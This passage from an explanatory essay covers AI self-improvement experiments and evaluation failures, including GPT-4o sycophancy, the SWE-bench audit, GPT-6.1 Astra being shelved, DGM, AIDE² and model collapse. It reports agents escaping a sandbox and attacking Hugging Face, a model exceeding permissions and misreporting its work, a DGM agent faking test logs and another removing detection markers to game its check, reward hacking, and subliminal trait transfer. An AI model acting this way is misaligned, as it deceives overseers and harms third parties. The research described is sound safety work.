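OpenAI had run automatic tests of the update's mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, along with safety tests that mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Experienced staff had also talked to the model to get a feel for its behaviour, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI had given the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users of the old version (*A/B testing*).

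The automatic tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test measured it. OpenAI trusted the test results and released the update. It completed the release on a Friday, and by Sunday early use had shown that something was wrong. The company changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

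OpenAI suggests that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have made the model more sycophantic. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably added to the problem because they can favour agreeable answers.

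Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 2 points above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering answer 3 points ahead. If the ratings count for 20 per cent of the total, the candid answer scores 1 point higher overall, but if they count for 50 per cent, the flattering one scores half a point higher. The order reverses when the weight passes 40 per cent, so two modest changes that each add weight to users' approval could together cause harm that neither would cause alone. Samuel protected his checkers program from a similar drift by fixing the value of one term himself.

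The A/B test was poorly suited to catch this fault because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. Training had made the model better at winning users' immediate approval, so users approved of it in the test. An evaluator is much more useful when its errors differ from those of the training signal. The expert testers' impressions were independent of that signal, which is probably why only the testers gave a warning.

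The sycophancy is better established than its cause. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and its account describes no experiment in which engineers removed the changes one at a time to see which mattered. The company's remedies do not depend much on the exact cause. It added sycophancy to its pre-release tests, planned an optional trial phase for volunteers, and promised to hold back models that behave badly even when the measurements look good. OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also says that no single default personality can suit the preferences of all 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week, which better testing cannot change.

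### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Sometimes the test itself is flawed. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers began using in August 2024 to compare models. Each problem comes from a real bug in open-source software. The model receives a description of the bug and the code from before it was fixed, and must write its own fix. It succeeds if its fix passes a set of hidden tests and doesn't break anything that worked before.

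OpenAI had already tried to remove bad problems when it made this set. Each of 1,699 problems from an earlier version was reviewed by three software engineers, and 500 were kept. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the problems.

For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4 per cent, or 82 problems:

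| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | 35.5% | The tests demand one particular way of writing the repair |
| Tests too wide | 18.8% | The tests check for features that the description never mentions |
| Other | 5.1% | Various faults in the tests or the description |

In one problem with narrow tests, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In another problem, with wide tests, the original programmer had fixed three faults at once, but the description covers only one. Models often repaired that fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

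The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to the problems that o3 found hard, not to all 500. The 82 flawed problems are about 16 per cent of the full set. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84 per cent, only slightly above the best score at the time. Much of the apparent slowdown could therefore have come from flaws in the test.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the description did not call for, and the model's written reasoning included information about that setting from the software's release notes. This suggested that the model's training text had contained parts of the solutions.

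To find out how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem, in up to 15 exchanges. Another model judged how much they revealed. All three reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. One of them, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number. People then checked the strongest examples that OpenAI published.

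The bad tests had lowered scores and the leaked solutions had raised them, so the total was no longer a clear measure of how well a model could program. A developer who blamed every failure on the model would have tried to fix faults that did not exist. The effect would be worse if such tests supplied the reward in training, because training would then penalise correct programs and reward any that happened to match the hidden details.

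Although the scoring is automatic, finding the cause took a lot of human work. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro. According to NeuronFeed, a later OpenAI audit found that about 30 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public problems were also seriously flawed.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI found the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra before release. They concerned *alignment*, the degree to which a model acts as its users and developers intend. Alignment had become more urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and used the incident to design a new test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a very hard or impossible task.

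GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, exceeded its permissions in 48 per cent of cases when it ran without the public version's safeguards. OpenAI reported 0 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. The company attributes the model's better alignment to changes throughout its training, from the selection of pre-training text to grading in reinforcement learning.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports less favourable evidence from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. The two tests ranked the models in opposite orders. A developer can remove the behaviour that an incident revealed without removing the wider tendency to exceed permission, and a test based on that incident cannot show whether that tendency remains.

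The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October, but OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model fell short "in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it reported its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It sometimes carried on without asking permission, and it did not always tell users accurately what it had done.

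According to Mint, the model had also become less likely to give up when a task became difficult, an improvement that OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorised actions. The persistence and the unauthorised actions may have a common cause, because training that rewards finished tasks makes a model less likely to stop, even to ask for permission. But the press reports name no specific change in data or reward that produced this pattern, and OpenAI had published no confirmed cause for the weakness it had found.

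Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* says that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and give it more reinforcement learning. This modern practice differs from Turing's plan, in which each new machine started its education from scratch. Keeping a trained model saves the cost of repeating its education, but engineers must then find and remove the unwanted lessons.

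OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November. Its system card, as quoted by thezvi, rates it about level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. GPT-6.1 had also failed on honest reporting, among other points, so this kind of fault was evidently hard to remove. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. A good test result is weaker evidence if the model might behave differently outside tests, and Turing's schoolmaster, who judged only by behaviour, would have had the same difficulty.

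### What developers do not publish

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies that made the models, and they choose what to publish. The fault in the GPT-4o update became public because users could see it. If the expert testers had stopped the update, outsiders might never have heard of it. Companies seldom report the faults that engineers fix during training or the ones they fail to explain. Published cases therefore cannot show how often developers find a weakness in time or diagnose it correctly.

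Companies also decide how much to explain. The programmer Simon Willison called OpenAI's first statement on GPT-4o "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer one, comparing it to a good report on a system failure (Willison, 2025). The SWE-bench audit suited OpenAI in one way, because it attributed results that might have looked like slow progress to faults in the test. But it also revealed leaked solutions in OpenAI's own models, and other programmers can examine the faulty tests. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders cannot examine it, and the press reports describe its faults but not how often they occurred.

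## Experiments with systems that improve their own code or training

Researchers can test the effect of a particular feature by running the same development cycle with and without it and comparing the results. They have done this with systems that rewrite their own scaffolds, produce their own training material or carry out research on other models. Readers cannot tell from a company's account of how it trained a model what would have happened if its engineers had done something else.

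How much such an experiment proves depends on whether the gains continue over many rounds, whether they carry over to tasks that weren't used to choose the changes, and whether the improved system makes further improvements faster than the original did. Only the last comparison tests recursive self-improvement, because an improver that never changes can also produce a long series of useful changes.

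### Training a model on its own correct solutions

Problems with known answers are easy to find, but few come with written-out reasoning that a model could learn from. *STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, describes a way for a model to write the reasoning itself:

1. Show the model a few worked examples and have it solve many problems step by step.
2. Keep the solutions that end in the right answer.
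3. For each problem the model got wrong, give it the right answer and ask for reasoning that leads there.
4. Fine-tune the model on the correct solutions from both steps.
5. Repeat with the fine-tuned model.

Suppose the model solves 400 of 1,000 problems, and the hints produce usable reasoning for another 250. The model then trains on these 650 solutions, and in the next round it may solve 500 problems without help. The method changes the model's weights, and the evaluator is just a list of answers.

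*Generative Reward Models* (2024) gives the formula for the training step, which minimises the average of −log P(reasoning, answer | question) over the solutions that passed the check. This makes the reasoning in those solutions more probable, whether or not it is valid. If a question has only two possible answers, a model that guesses will pass half the time, and training will reinforce the nonsensical reasoning behind those guesses. *STaR* reports this as an unsolved problem. The model also has to do better than chance at the start, and GPT-2 was too weak to start improving even on arithmetic.

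According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning methods, the gains from STaR were comparable to those from fine-tuning a model 30 times larger. STaR trained the model on its own output, but people supplied the answers. The loop also ends on its own, because the training set stops growing once the model stops solving new problems.

Later versions of STaR learn more from each round. V-STaR keeps the wrong solutions that STaR discards and pairs them with correct ones to train a verifier, a second model that picks the best of several answers. The survey reports that V-STaR improves results by 4 to 17 per cent on common tests of programming and mathematics. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) proposes applying the same loop to the strategies a model uses to find a solution, as well as to the finished reasoning. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which is rewarded for correct answers,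 learns from much the same signal.

*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly trains a model to be safer, using its failures instead of its successes. In each round, the system attacks the model with several automated red-teaming methods and collects the attacks that produce unsafe answers. It tries different training methods on these attacks in small runs, then trains the model at full scale with the most promising ones. It adopts the new version with the largest safety gain, provided that version still follows instructions and does not refuse too many harmless requests. If no version qualifies, the loop stops.

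Zheng and colleagues tested ReSI on four models. The training did not include X-Teaming, an attack method that adapts over several turns of conversation. X-Teaming's average success rate still fell from 86 per cent to 31 per cent, so the gain carried over to a new kind of attack. The lowest rate among the leading commercial models in the comparison was 57 per cent, but those models had not gone through this kind of concentrated safety training. A fairer comparison is with two existing safety-training methods, which ReSI matched or beat on X-Teaming. The researchers call the system recursive only in a limited sense, because only the target model changes. The search procedure and the tests stay fixed, so a safer model does not make the next round of safety training any better.

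### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Changing a scaffold takes far fewer resources than retraining a model, and a model that can program can make the change itself. The idea of a program that rewrites itself is older than language models. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, which would change its own code only after proving mathematically that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are infeasible for almost any realistic change. Even a new tool that looks useful may cause the model using it to make mistakes.

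Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system (DGM) starts with a simple coding agent, consisting of a language model and a scaffold with two tools. One tool runs commands, and the other views and overwrites whole files. The agent may rewrite any part of its scaffold, but the model's weights stay fixed. Each round works like this:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
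2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a problem the parent failed to solve and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent tries ten programming problems and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. The best agents get another 140.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it works and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

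The system favours parents that score well and have few working children. For an agent that solves a share α of its problems and has *n* such children, the chance of selection is proportional to

1/(1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

An agent that solves 50 per cent and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. An agent that solves 40 per cent and has no children gets 0.27 × 1, so the system is almost three times as likely to pick it. This keeps the search from following only one line of descent, which was the danger for hill-climbers like Samuel's checkers program. It helped in practice, since two of the best agent's ancestors did worse than their own parents.

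After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems from SWE-bench Verified, up from 20 per cent for the original. This was close to the 51 per cent that the best open-source agent designed by people scored on the same problems. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, a separate run of the DGM raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. A human engineer might have made the same changes. The agents learned to edit single lines instead of whole files, to try again when a first attempt changed nothing relevant, and to produce several solutions and have a model choose between them.

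A SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 problems cost about $350, so evaluation was a large part of the expense. OpenAI later found faulty tests and leaked solutions in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark used in the run. Those flaws affect the original agent as well as its descendants, so they cast more doubt on the absolute scores than on the improvement.

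Zhang and colleagues checked whether the improvements carried over to other models and other problems:

| Agent developed on | Tested on | Original agent | Best rewritten agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
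| Polyglot, o3-mini | Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent developed on SWE-bench did much better almost everywhere. The one developed on Polyglot gained little over the original when it ran on a different model, and differences of just over one point could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues count these small gains as evidence of generality too, which seems generous. They leave open whether improvement would have continued past 80 rounds.

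### A log of tests that never ran

While working with the DGM, the researchers found that an agent had reported passing tests that were never run. A coding agent normally checks its work by calling a tool that runs the tests and returns the results. This agent called no tool and instead wrote, as ordinary text, a command to run the tests and a convincing reply in which all six had passed. It then added a summary of what each test had verified and an explanation of why they had finished so quickly.

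Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that the agent later took the false log as evidence that its changes had passed every test, because an agent's earlier output becomes part of its input. The researchers noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model inside the agent, tended to write false logs when its input grew very long, so the fault probably came from the model and not from the agent's changes to its own code. A language model trained on many test logs can easily continue a text with another one, without any intention to deceive.

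The researchers then had the DGM try to fix the problem. They made the scaffold insert markers into the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If a marker turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call, and the agent lost points. The agents could not see the checking code and were told to leave the markers alone. The highest possible score was 2.

In a run of 150 rounds, one line of agents legitimately reached a score of 1.67 by improving its records of tool use and filtering out invented results. Another agent scored a perfect 2 after only two changes. It had replaced the markers in the log with a different format, so the model had no markers to imitate and the check found none in its text. Invented tool calls could therefore continue unnoticed.

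The removal of the markers was a separate event from the invented log, and it is more worrying for self-improvement. The invented log was a fault in one agent's work, but removing the markers was a change to the code that earned the best possible score. By score alone, that agent was the best of the run, ahead of the one that had made honest progress. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see the checking code. Hiding that code helped but was not enough, because the check still depended on a log that the agents could edit.

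The researchers caught the change because the DGM records every edit and a person could read the record. That safeguard works well for short changes to a small scaffold. The researchers reported no sign of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents, which all ran in closed environments with time limits.

### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) introduced a Google DeepMind system that uses variation and selection to improve programs of almost any kind, whereas the DGM improves agents. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluation function that scores each version. AlphaEvolve stores versions in a database. In each round, it shows some of them, with their scores, to Google's Gemini models, which propose edits. AlphaEvolve then runs the evaluation function on the edited program and adds promising versions to the database for later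 rounds.

The evaluation function runs the code, so a proposal that only sounds good gets no credit. This limits the method to problems where a program can measure success, but mathematics and engineering have many of these. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best previously known method for that case, from 1969, needed 49. On a collection of more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in about 20 per cent. In comparison runs on two of its tasks, AlphaEvolve did worse without the evolutionary search and also when it used only a small language model, so both the search and the larger models contributed.

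AlphaEvolve also worked on the code that Google uses to train Gemini. It sped up one frequently used calculation by 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. These figures imply that the calculation took up only about a twentieth of the training time. Another program it wrote improved the way Google assigns jobs to computers and recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing power.

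Gemini is the model inside AlphaEvolve, so this is a case of an AI system making its own successor slightly more efficient to train. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a 1 per cent saving equals a little over three days of ordinary progress. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and note that each cycle of improvement takes months. Their results show that an AI system can improve real training code, but they did not test whether training Gemini more efficiently makes AlphaEvolve better at finding further savings.

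### Research agents that other agents rewrite

AIDE², from the company Weco AI, is aimed more directly at AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent edits a piece of code to raise a score within a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's scaffold. The research agent sees a public score while it works, but the outer loop judges it by a private score, computed on data the research agent never sees. A new version of the research agent replaces the current one only if its average private score is higher.

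The fixed budget prevents an agent from winning by using more resources. The private data guard against changes that improve only the public score. They seem to have been needed, since about a quarter of the rejected versions had beaten the current agent on that score.

The main run lasted eight days. The outer agent proposed 99 new versions, and the system accepted seven. The average private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Srikanth and colleagues then tried the agents on four sets of tasks that had played no part in the selection:

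| Agent | Programming contests | Machine-learning competitions | Weather forecasting | Machine-learning research code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1536 | 0.678 | 0.262 | 15.0% |
| After step 47 | 1713 | 0.730 | 0.798 | 19.7% |
| After step 85 (final) | 1790 | 0.722 | 0.793 | 19.9% |
| Built by engineers | 1511 | 0.708 | 0.404 | 19.6% |

The gains clearly carried over, even to weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks, but the forecasting result comes from a single task with three attempts per agent. On research code, the final agent only matched the one built by engineers. Weco made everything in this comparison except the test sets. The table shows its most productive run, and two other runs produced only two and four accepted changes.

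Most of the improvement came by step 47. Over the remaining steps, the contest score rose further, the score on research code barely changed, and the other two fell slightly. Some of this may be noise, but the gains did not grow over time, as they should if each improvement helped produce the next.

The biggest changes to the agent dealt with familiar engineering problems. The original always built on its best solution so far and put its whole history into most of its requests to the model. The final version keeps several approaches going at once and sends short summaries. By the end of a run, its requests are 7 to about 50 times shorter, so the same budget pays for more attempts. The rewriting also left some clutter, such as a rule that was supposed to stop the agent from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck. When the researchers replayed the rule over the finished runs, it never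 changed a choice. Srikanth and colleagues admit they cannot tell which parts of the final agent matter.

A good scaffold can sometimes make up for a weaker model. With a budget of $20 per attempt at the programming contests, Google's inexpensive Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 in the final scaffold, while Anthropic's much more expensive Fable 5 scored 1796 in the original one. But the new scaffold did not clearly help Fable 5 on the machine-learning competitions.

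Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking, using code for graphics processors. An agent tried to make a small piece of code faster in an isolated test, and the researchers then put the revised code into a real training program. They counted a case as reward hacking if less than half of the speed-up survived or the code crashed. The rate fell from 55 per cent for the original agent to 32 per cent for the final one, although the agents had not been selected for this. The rate for the agent built by engineers was 39 per cent, but with only 38 cases, it differed from the final agent by just three. The definition also includes honest failures, since code can crash in a new setting even if the agent did not try to game the test.

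One accepted change affected the evaluation. The scoring program for one task had a bug that made it fail completely whenever a single test case failed, and the new agent included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues present the patch as a sign of good behaviour, because the agent repaired the test and did not exploit it. The repair was sensible, but it probably also raised the agent's score. An agent that can repair its evaluation may also be able to make harmful changes to it, as the DGM's missing markers showed.

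### Automated research on alignment

In the next experiments, AI systems researched how to train other models but were not themselves changed. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an April 2026 experiment on how a teacher can train a pupil more capable than itself. A weak model labels training examples, with some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from them. Each method is scored by the share it recovers of the gap between the weak model's performance and the performance the strong model would reach if trained on correct labels. If the weak model scores 60 and the strong model would score 80 with correct labels, a method that brings the strong model to 70 recovers 0.5 of the gap.

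Two human researchers spent seven days improving known methods and recovered 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem, each starting from a different idea and sharing results with the others. After five more days and about 800 hours of combined work, they recovered 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

The comparison is less one-sided than it looks, partly because the problem suited automation unusually well. A single number measured success, and the agents could check it repeatedly. Their best method recovered 0.94 on a new set of mathematics problems but only 0.47 on programming. It produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model than those in the experiment. Some agents also found ways around the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right and used that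 in place of the weak teacher. People had to find and exclude such results.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that automated researchers had mitigated ten alignment failures, and it compared their work with that of 28 human researchers. Such a comparison tests whether AI can take over a stage of the development cycle from people. The choice of failures matters as much as the number of people. Zheng and colleagues call the failures mitigated by automated researchers so far "well-characterized", so somebody had already noticed each fault and worked out how to recognise it. In the GPT-4o case, that step went wrong because OpenAI had no test for flattery.

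Neither experiment can show recursive self-improvement. Anthropic would have to use the improved models as researchers and check whether they found the next improvement sooner. Better alignment might not speed up that research at all, since a model can become more honest without becoming a better researcher.

### Whether an improved system improves itself faster

The DGM experiment comes closer to testing this, because it included a version in which the original agent made every change. That version still produced better and better coding agents, but they never took over the job of rewriting. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version without an archive, which always built on the latest working agent, and one that always built on the best:

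| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The Polyglot scores here come from a sample of 50 problems, so they differ from the full-benchmark results. On both tests, the full system finished at least ten points ahead of the version with a fixed improver, whose gains tapered off early. Self-modification was also more reliable in the full system. There, 51 per cent of new agents could still edit code, compared with 33 per cent when the original agent did all the rewriting. These results are evidence that better coding agents are better at improving coding agents.

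But this evidence is modest. The two versions ran for the same number of rounds, but the full system cost about $22,000 and the version with the fixed improver about $10,000. The fixed improver gained more points per dollar, although it plateaued early, which suggests that more money might not have helped it much. Removing the archive also hurt performance far more than fixing the improver did, so the DGM benefited more from keeping a wide choice of ancestors than from its agents' growing skill. And because the experiment compares final scores, it does not measure feedback strength and cannot show that each round made the next one more productive.

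The DGM also relies on the assumption that an agent that solves more programming problems will be better at rewriting itself, which may not hold. Suppose one agent solves 45 per cent of the problems and its descendants average 44 per cent, while another solves 40 per cent and its descendants average 50 per cent. The DGM's score would favour the first as a parent, although the second is more useful for further improvement. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a later system called the Huxley-Gödel Machine addresses this problem by evaluating each agent on its whole line of descent.

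The DGM is also limited because its agents cannot change the archive or the rule for choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes later systems, including one called Hyperagents, that can change their own procedure for making changes, and credits them with gains in several fields. In Good's terms, this moves some of the type II learning from the researchers to the machine. But a system that can rewrite its improvement procedure does not necessarily make it better, and showing that it has done so requires a direct comparison.

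Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call the *ignition test*. In the main AIDE² run, the agent built by engineers had made all 99 proposals, so none of the rewritten agents had done any rewriting. For the ignition test, they put the agent from step 47 in the outer loop and had it try to improve a copy of itself. In the comparison group, the agent built by engineers tried to improve the same starting agent. Each group had three runs of 50 steps.

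The runs led by the promoted agent ended at an average score of 0.780, and those led by the engineers' agent at 0.782. The promoted agent's runs got close to their final level after about 20 steps, while the others took about 40. The promoted agent may therefore have made improvements faster, but results varied so much between runs that Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive and claim only that the promoted agent was not obviously worse.

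More runs would settle the matter, but each step of a run requires testing a new agent on a whole set of research tasks, and a proper comparison would also require testing the final agents on new tasks. Srikanth and colleagues describe the cost as prohibitive. Luck also affects both the scores and the selection of agents, because an agent may do well on its tasks by chance and the outer loop may then keep a worse agent and build on it. It is therefore much harder to measure whether an agent has become better at making improvements than whether it has become a better programmer.

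## Experiments on faults that pass from one round to the next

If a development cycle keeps a worse agent because of a lucky score, the next round builds on that worse agent. Turing's plan limited this danger because each new machine started its education from scratch. Developers now often continue training an existing model or train a new model on an older one's output, so the older model's faults can carry over. Researchers have produced such faults on purpose to see how they spread and what stops them.

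### Why rare cases disappear

Repeated copying can lose information even if every step works as intended. Suppose a program draws 100 values at random from a bell curve and fits a new bell curve to them. It then draws 100 values from the new curve, fits a third one, and so on. The *variance* of a curve, which is the average squared distance of its values from their mean, measures how varied the values are.

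The program doesn't know the true mean, so it measures distances from the mean of its own 100 values. That mean fits those values better than the true mean does, which makes the distances slightly too short. If the true variance is σ² and the sample has *n* values, the squared gap between the two means averages σ²/*n*, and the fitted variance falls short by the same amount:

expected new variance = σ² − σ²/*n* = σ² × (*n* − 1)/*n*

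With 100 values, the expected variance falls by 1 per cent a round. After 100 rounds it is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 per cent of the original. A few runs that keep much more of their variance raise this average, and half of all runs end with less than about 13 per cent.

The loss is greatest among rare values. In any bell curve, 4.6 per cent of values lie more than two standard deviations from the mean (the standard deviation is the square root of the variance). If the variance shrinks to 37 per cent of its original value and the mean stays the same, only about 0.1 per cent of values lie beyond those original limits, and most samples of 100 contain none. Rare facts can be lost in the same way. If one text in 100 mentions a certain disease, a random sample of 100 texts has a 37 per cent chance of leaving it out, and a model that learns only from that sample cannot recover it.

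Statisticians can correct the shortfall by dividing the sum of the squared distances by 99 instead of 100, which keeps the expected variance constant. But *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance still shrinks to zero if the rounds continue long enough. This happens because the chance rises and falls multiply. For example, a rise of 10 per cent followed by a fall of 10 per cent leaves 99 per cent of the original variance.

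Larger samples slow the process. With 10,000 values a round, the expected variance takes 10,000 rounds to fall to 37 per cent of its original value. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) likewise conclude that forgetting "takes a long time" in simple cases with many samples.

### The 2024 model collapse experiment

Shumailov and colleagues call this degeneration *model collapse*, and they also tested for it in a language model. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They gave it the training text in blocks of 64 tokens, had it write the next 64 tokens after each block, and fine-tuned the next model on this output.

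They measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20. When later rounds used no original text, they reported a loss of performance "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". When they mixed in a random 10 per cent of the original text each round, the loss was only minor. However, they also trained those models for twice as many passes through the data, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.

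Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model trained on generated text placed a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. By the fifth generation, the continuation was about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages. Later models produced more of the text to which the original model assigned the highest probability, but also some passages that it would never have produced. These passages were the result of accumulated errors, so they did not restore the rare cases that had disappeared.

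### What happens if developers keep the original data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected that most such experiments throw away the old data each round, whereas developers usually add to it. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, the second on 2 trillion and the third on 15 trillion.

Researchers trained small language models from scratch on simple children's stories. The models got steadily worse when each round's generated stories replaced the previous set, but their error stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones. To check whether having more text was the only reason for the difference, they also replaced the old stories with a larger generated set each round. Those models still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the original stories mattered.

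GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote those original stories, so the experiment shows the benefit of keeping a fixed starting set but does not test whether human writing has any special value.

A simple mathematical model explains the difference. If the developers keep everything, the new batch in round *n* makes up only one part in *n* of the data. Its chance error moves the model only 1/*n* as far, which adds 1/*n*² to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never passes 1.65. If each batch replaces the last, every round adds a full unit, and if the replacement batches grow, round *n* adds 1/*n*. In units of the first round's error, the totals are roughly:

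| Rounds | Replace the data | Replace with ever larger sets | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Keeping the original data does not prevent all the damage. In an experiment with pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly, and the models stopped producing details such as glasses.

Later papers draw different conclusions from this research. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) cites many studies in which adding to the original data kept the error bounded. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) stresses that loops degrade if each round brings in too little fresh real data. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* gives a more pessimistic account, in which even a very small share of generated data can cause collapse and using a larger model does not prevent it.

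Part of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word in their mathematics only for error that grows without limit, so a model can avoid collapse in their sense and still permanently lose rare cases. The practical danger seems modest for developers who keep their old data and keep collecting new text, and greater in fields where real examples are scarce.

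These experiments also omitted the checks that developers apply to model-written training material. Checking removes wrong answers but doesn't restore variety. If a model has two correct methods for solving a problem and uses one of them 90 per cent of the time, filtering for correct answers leaves that proportion unchanged.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which one model acquires a trait from another through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated part of the work. The basic experiment goes like this:

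1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as owls.
2. They ask it to continue sequences of random numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. They fine-tune a student, which is a fresh copy of the same original model, on the remaining numbers.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

A second student learns from numbers written by a model without the instruction, to show the effect of training on numbers alone. Cloud and colleagues also trained students on computer code and written reasoning, and students picked up misaligned behaviour as well as preferences. Their main experiments used OpenAI models that the public can no longer fine-tune, so van der Weijden and colleagues used three smaller models with public weights.

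The effect can be very large. Each student was fine-tuned on 10,000 answers and tested for preferences for politicians and actors as well as animals. After training on numbers from a teacher that preferred Donald Trump, a student based on the Chinese model Qwen named him in about 78 per cent of its answers. The comparison student named him in 0.06 per cent.

The effect is also erratic. Qwen students trained on numbers from teachers with a preference for dogs, elephants or tigers named those animals less often than the comparison student did. Google's Gemma showed a weaker effect than Qwen, and the French model Ministral showed almost none. Chess moves transmitted preferences less well than numbers did.

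Ordinary inspection would not have found the signal. Given one set of numbers from a panda-loving teacher and one ordinary set, a simple classifier trained to tell them apart would rank them correctly 53 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. The students' behaviour was easier to spot, because after the animal training only about half of Qwen's answers were clean replies to the question, down from about 99 per cent.

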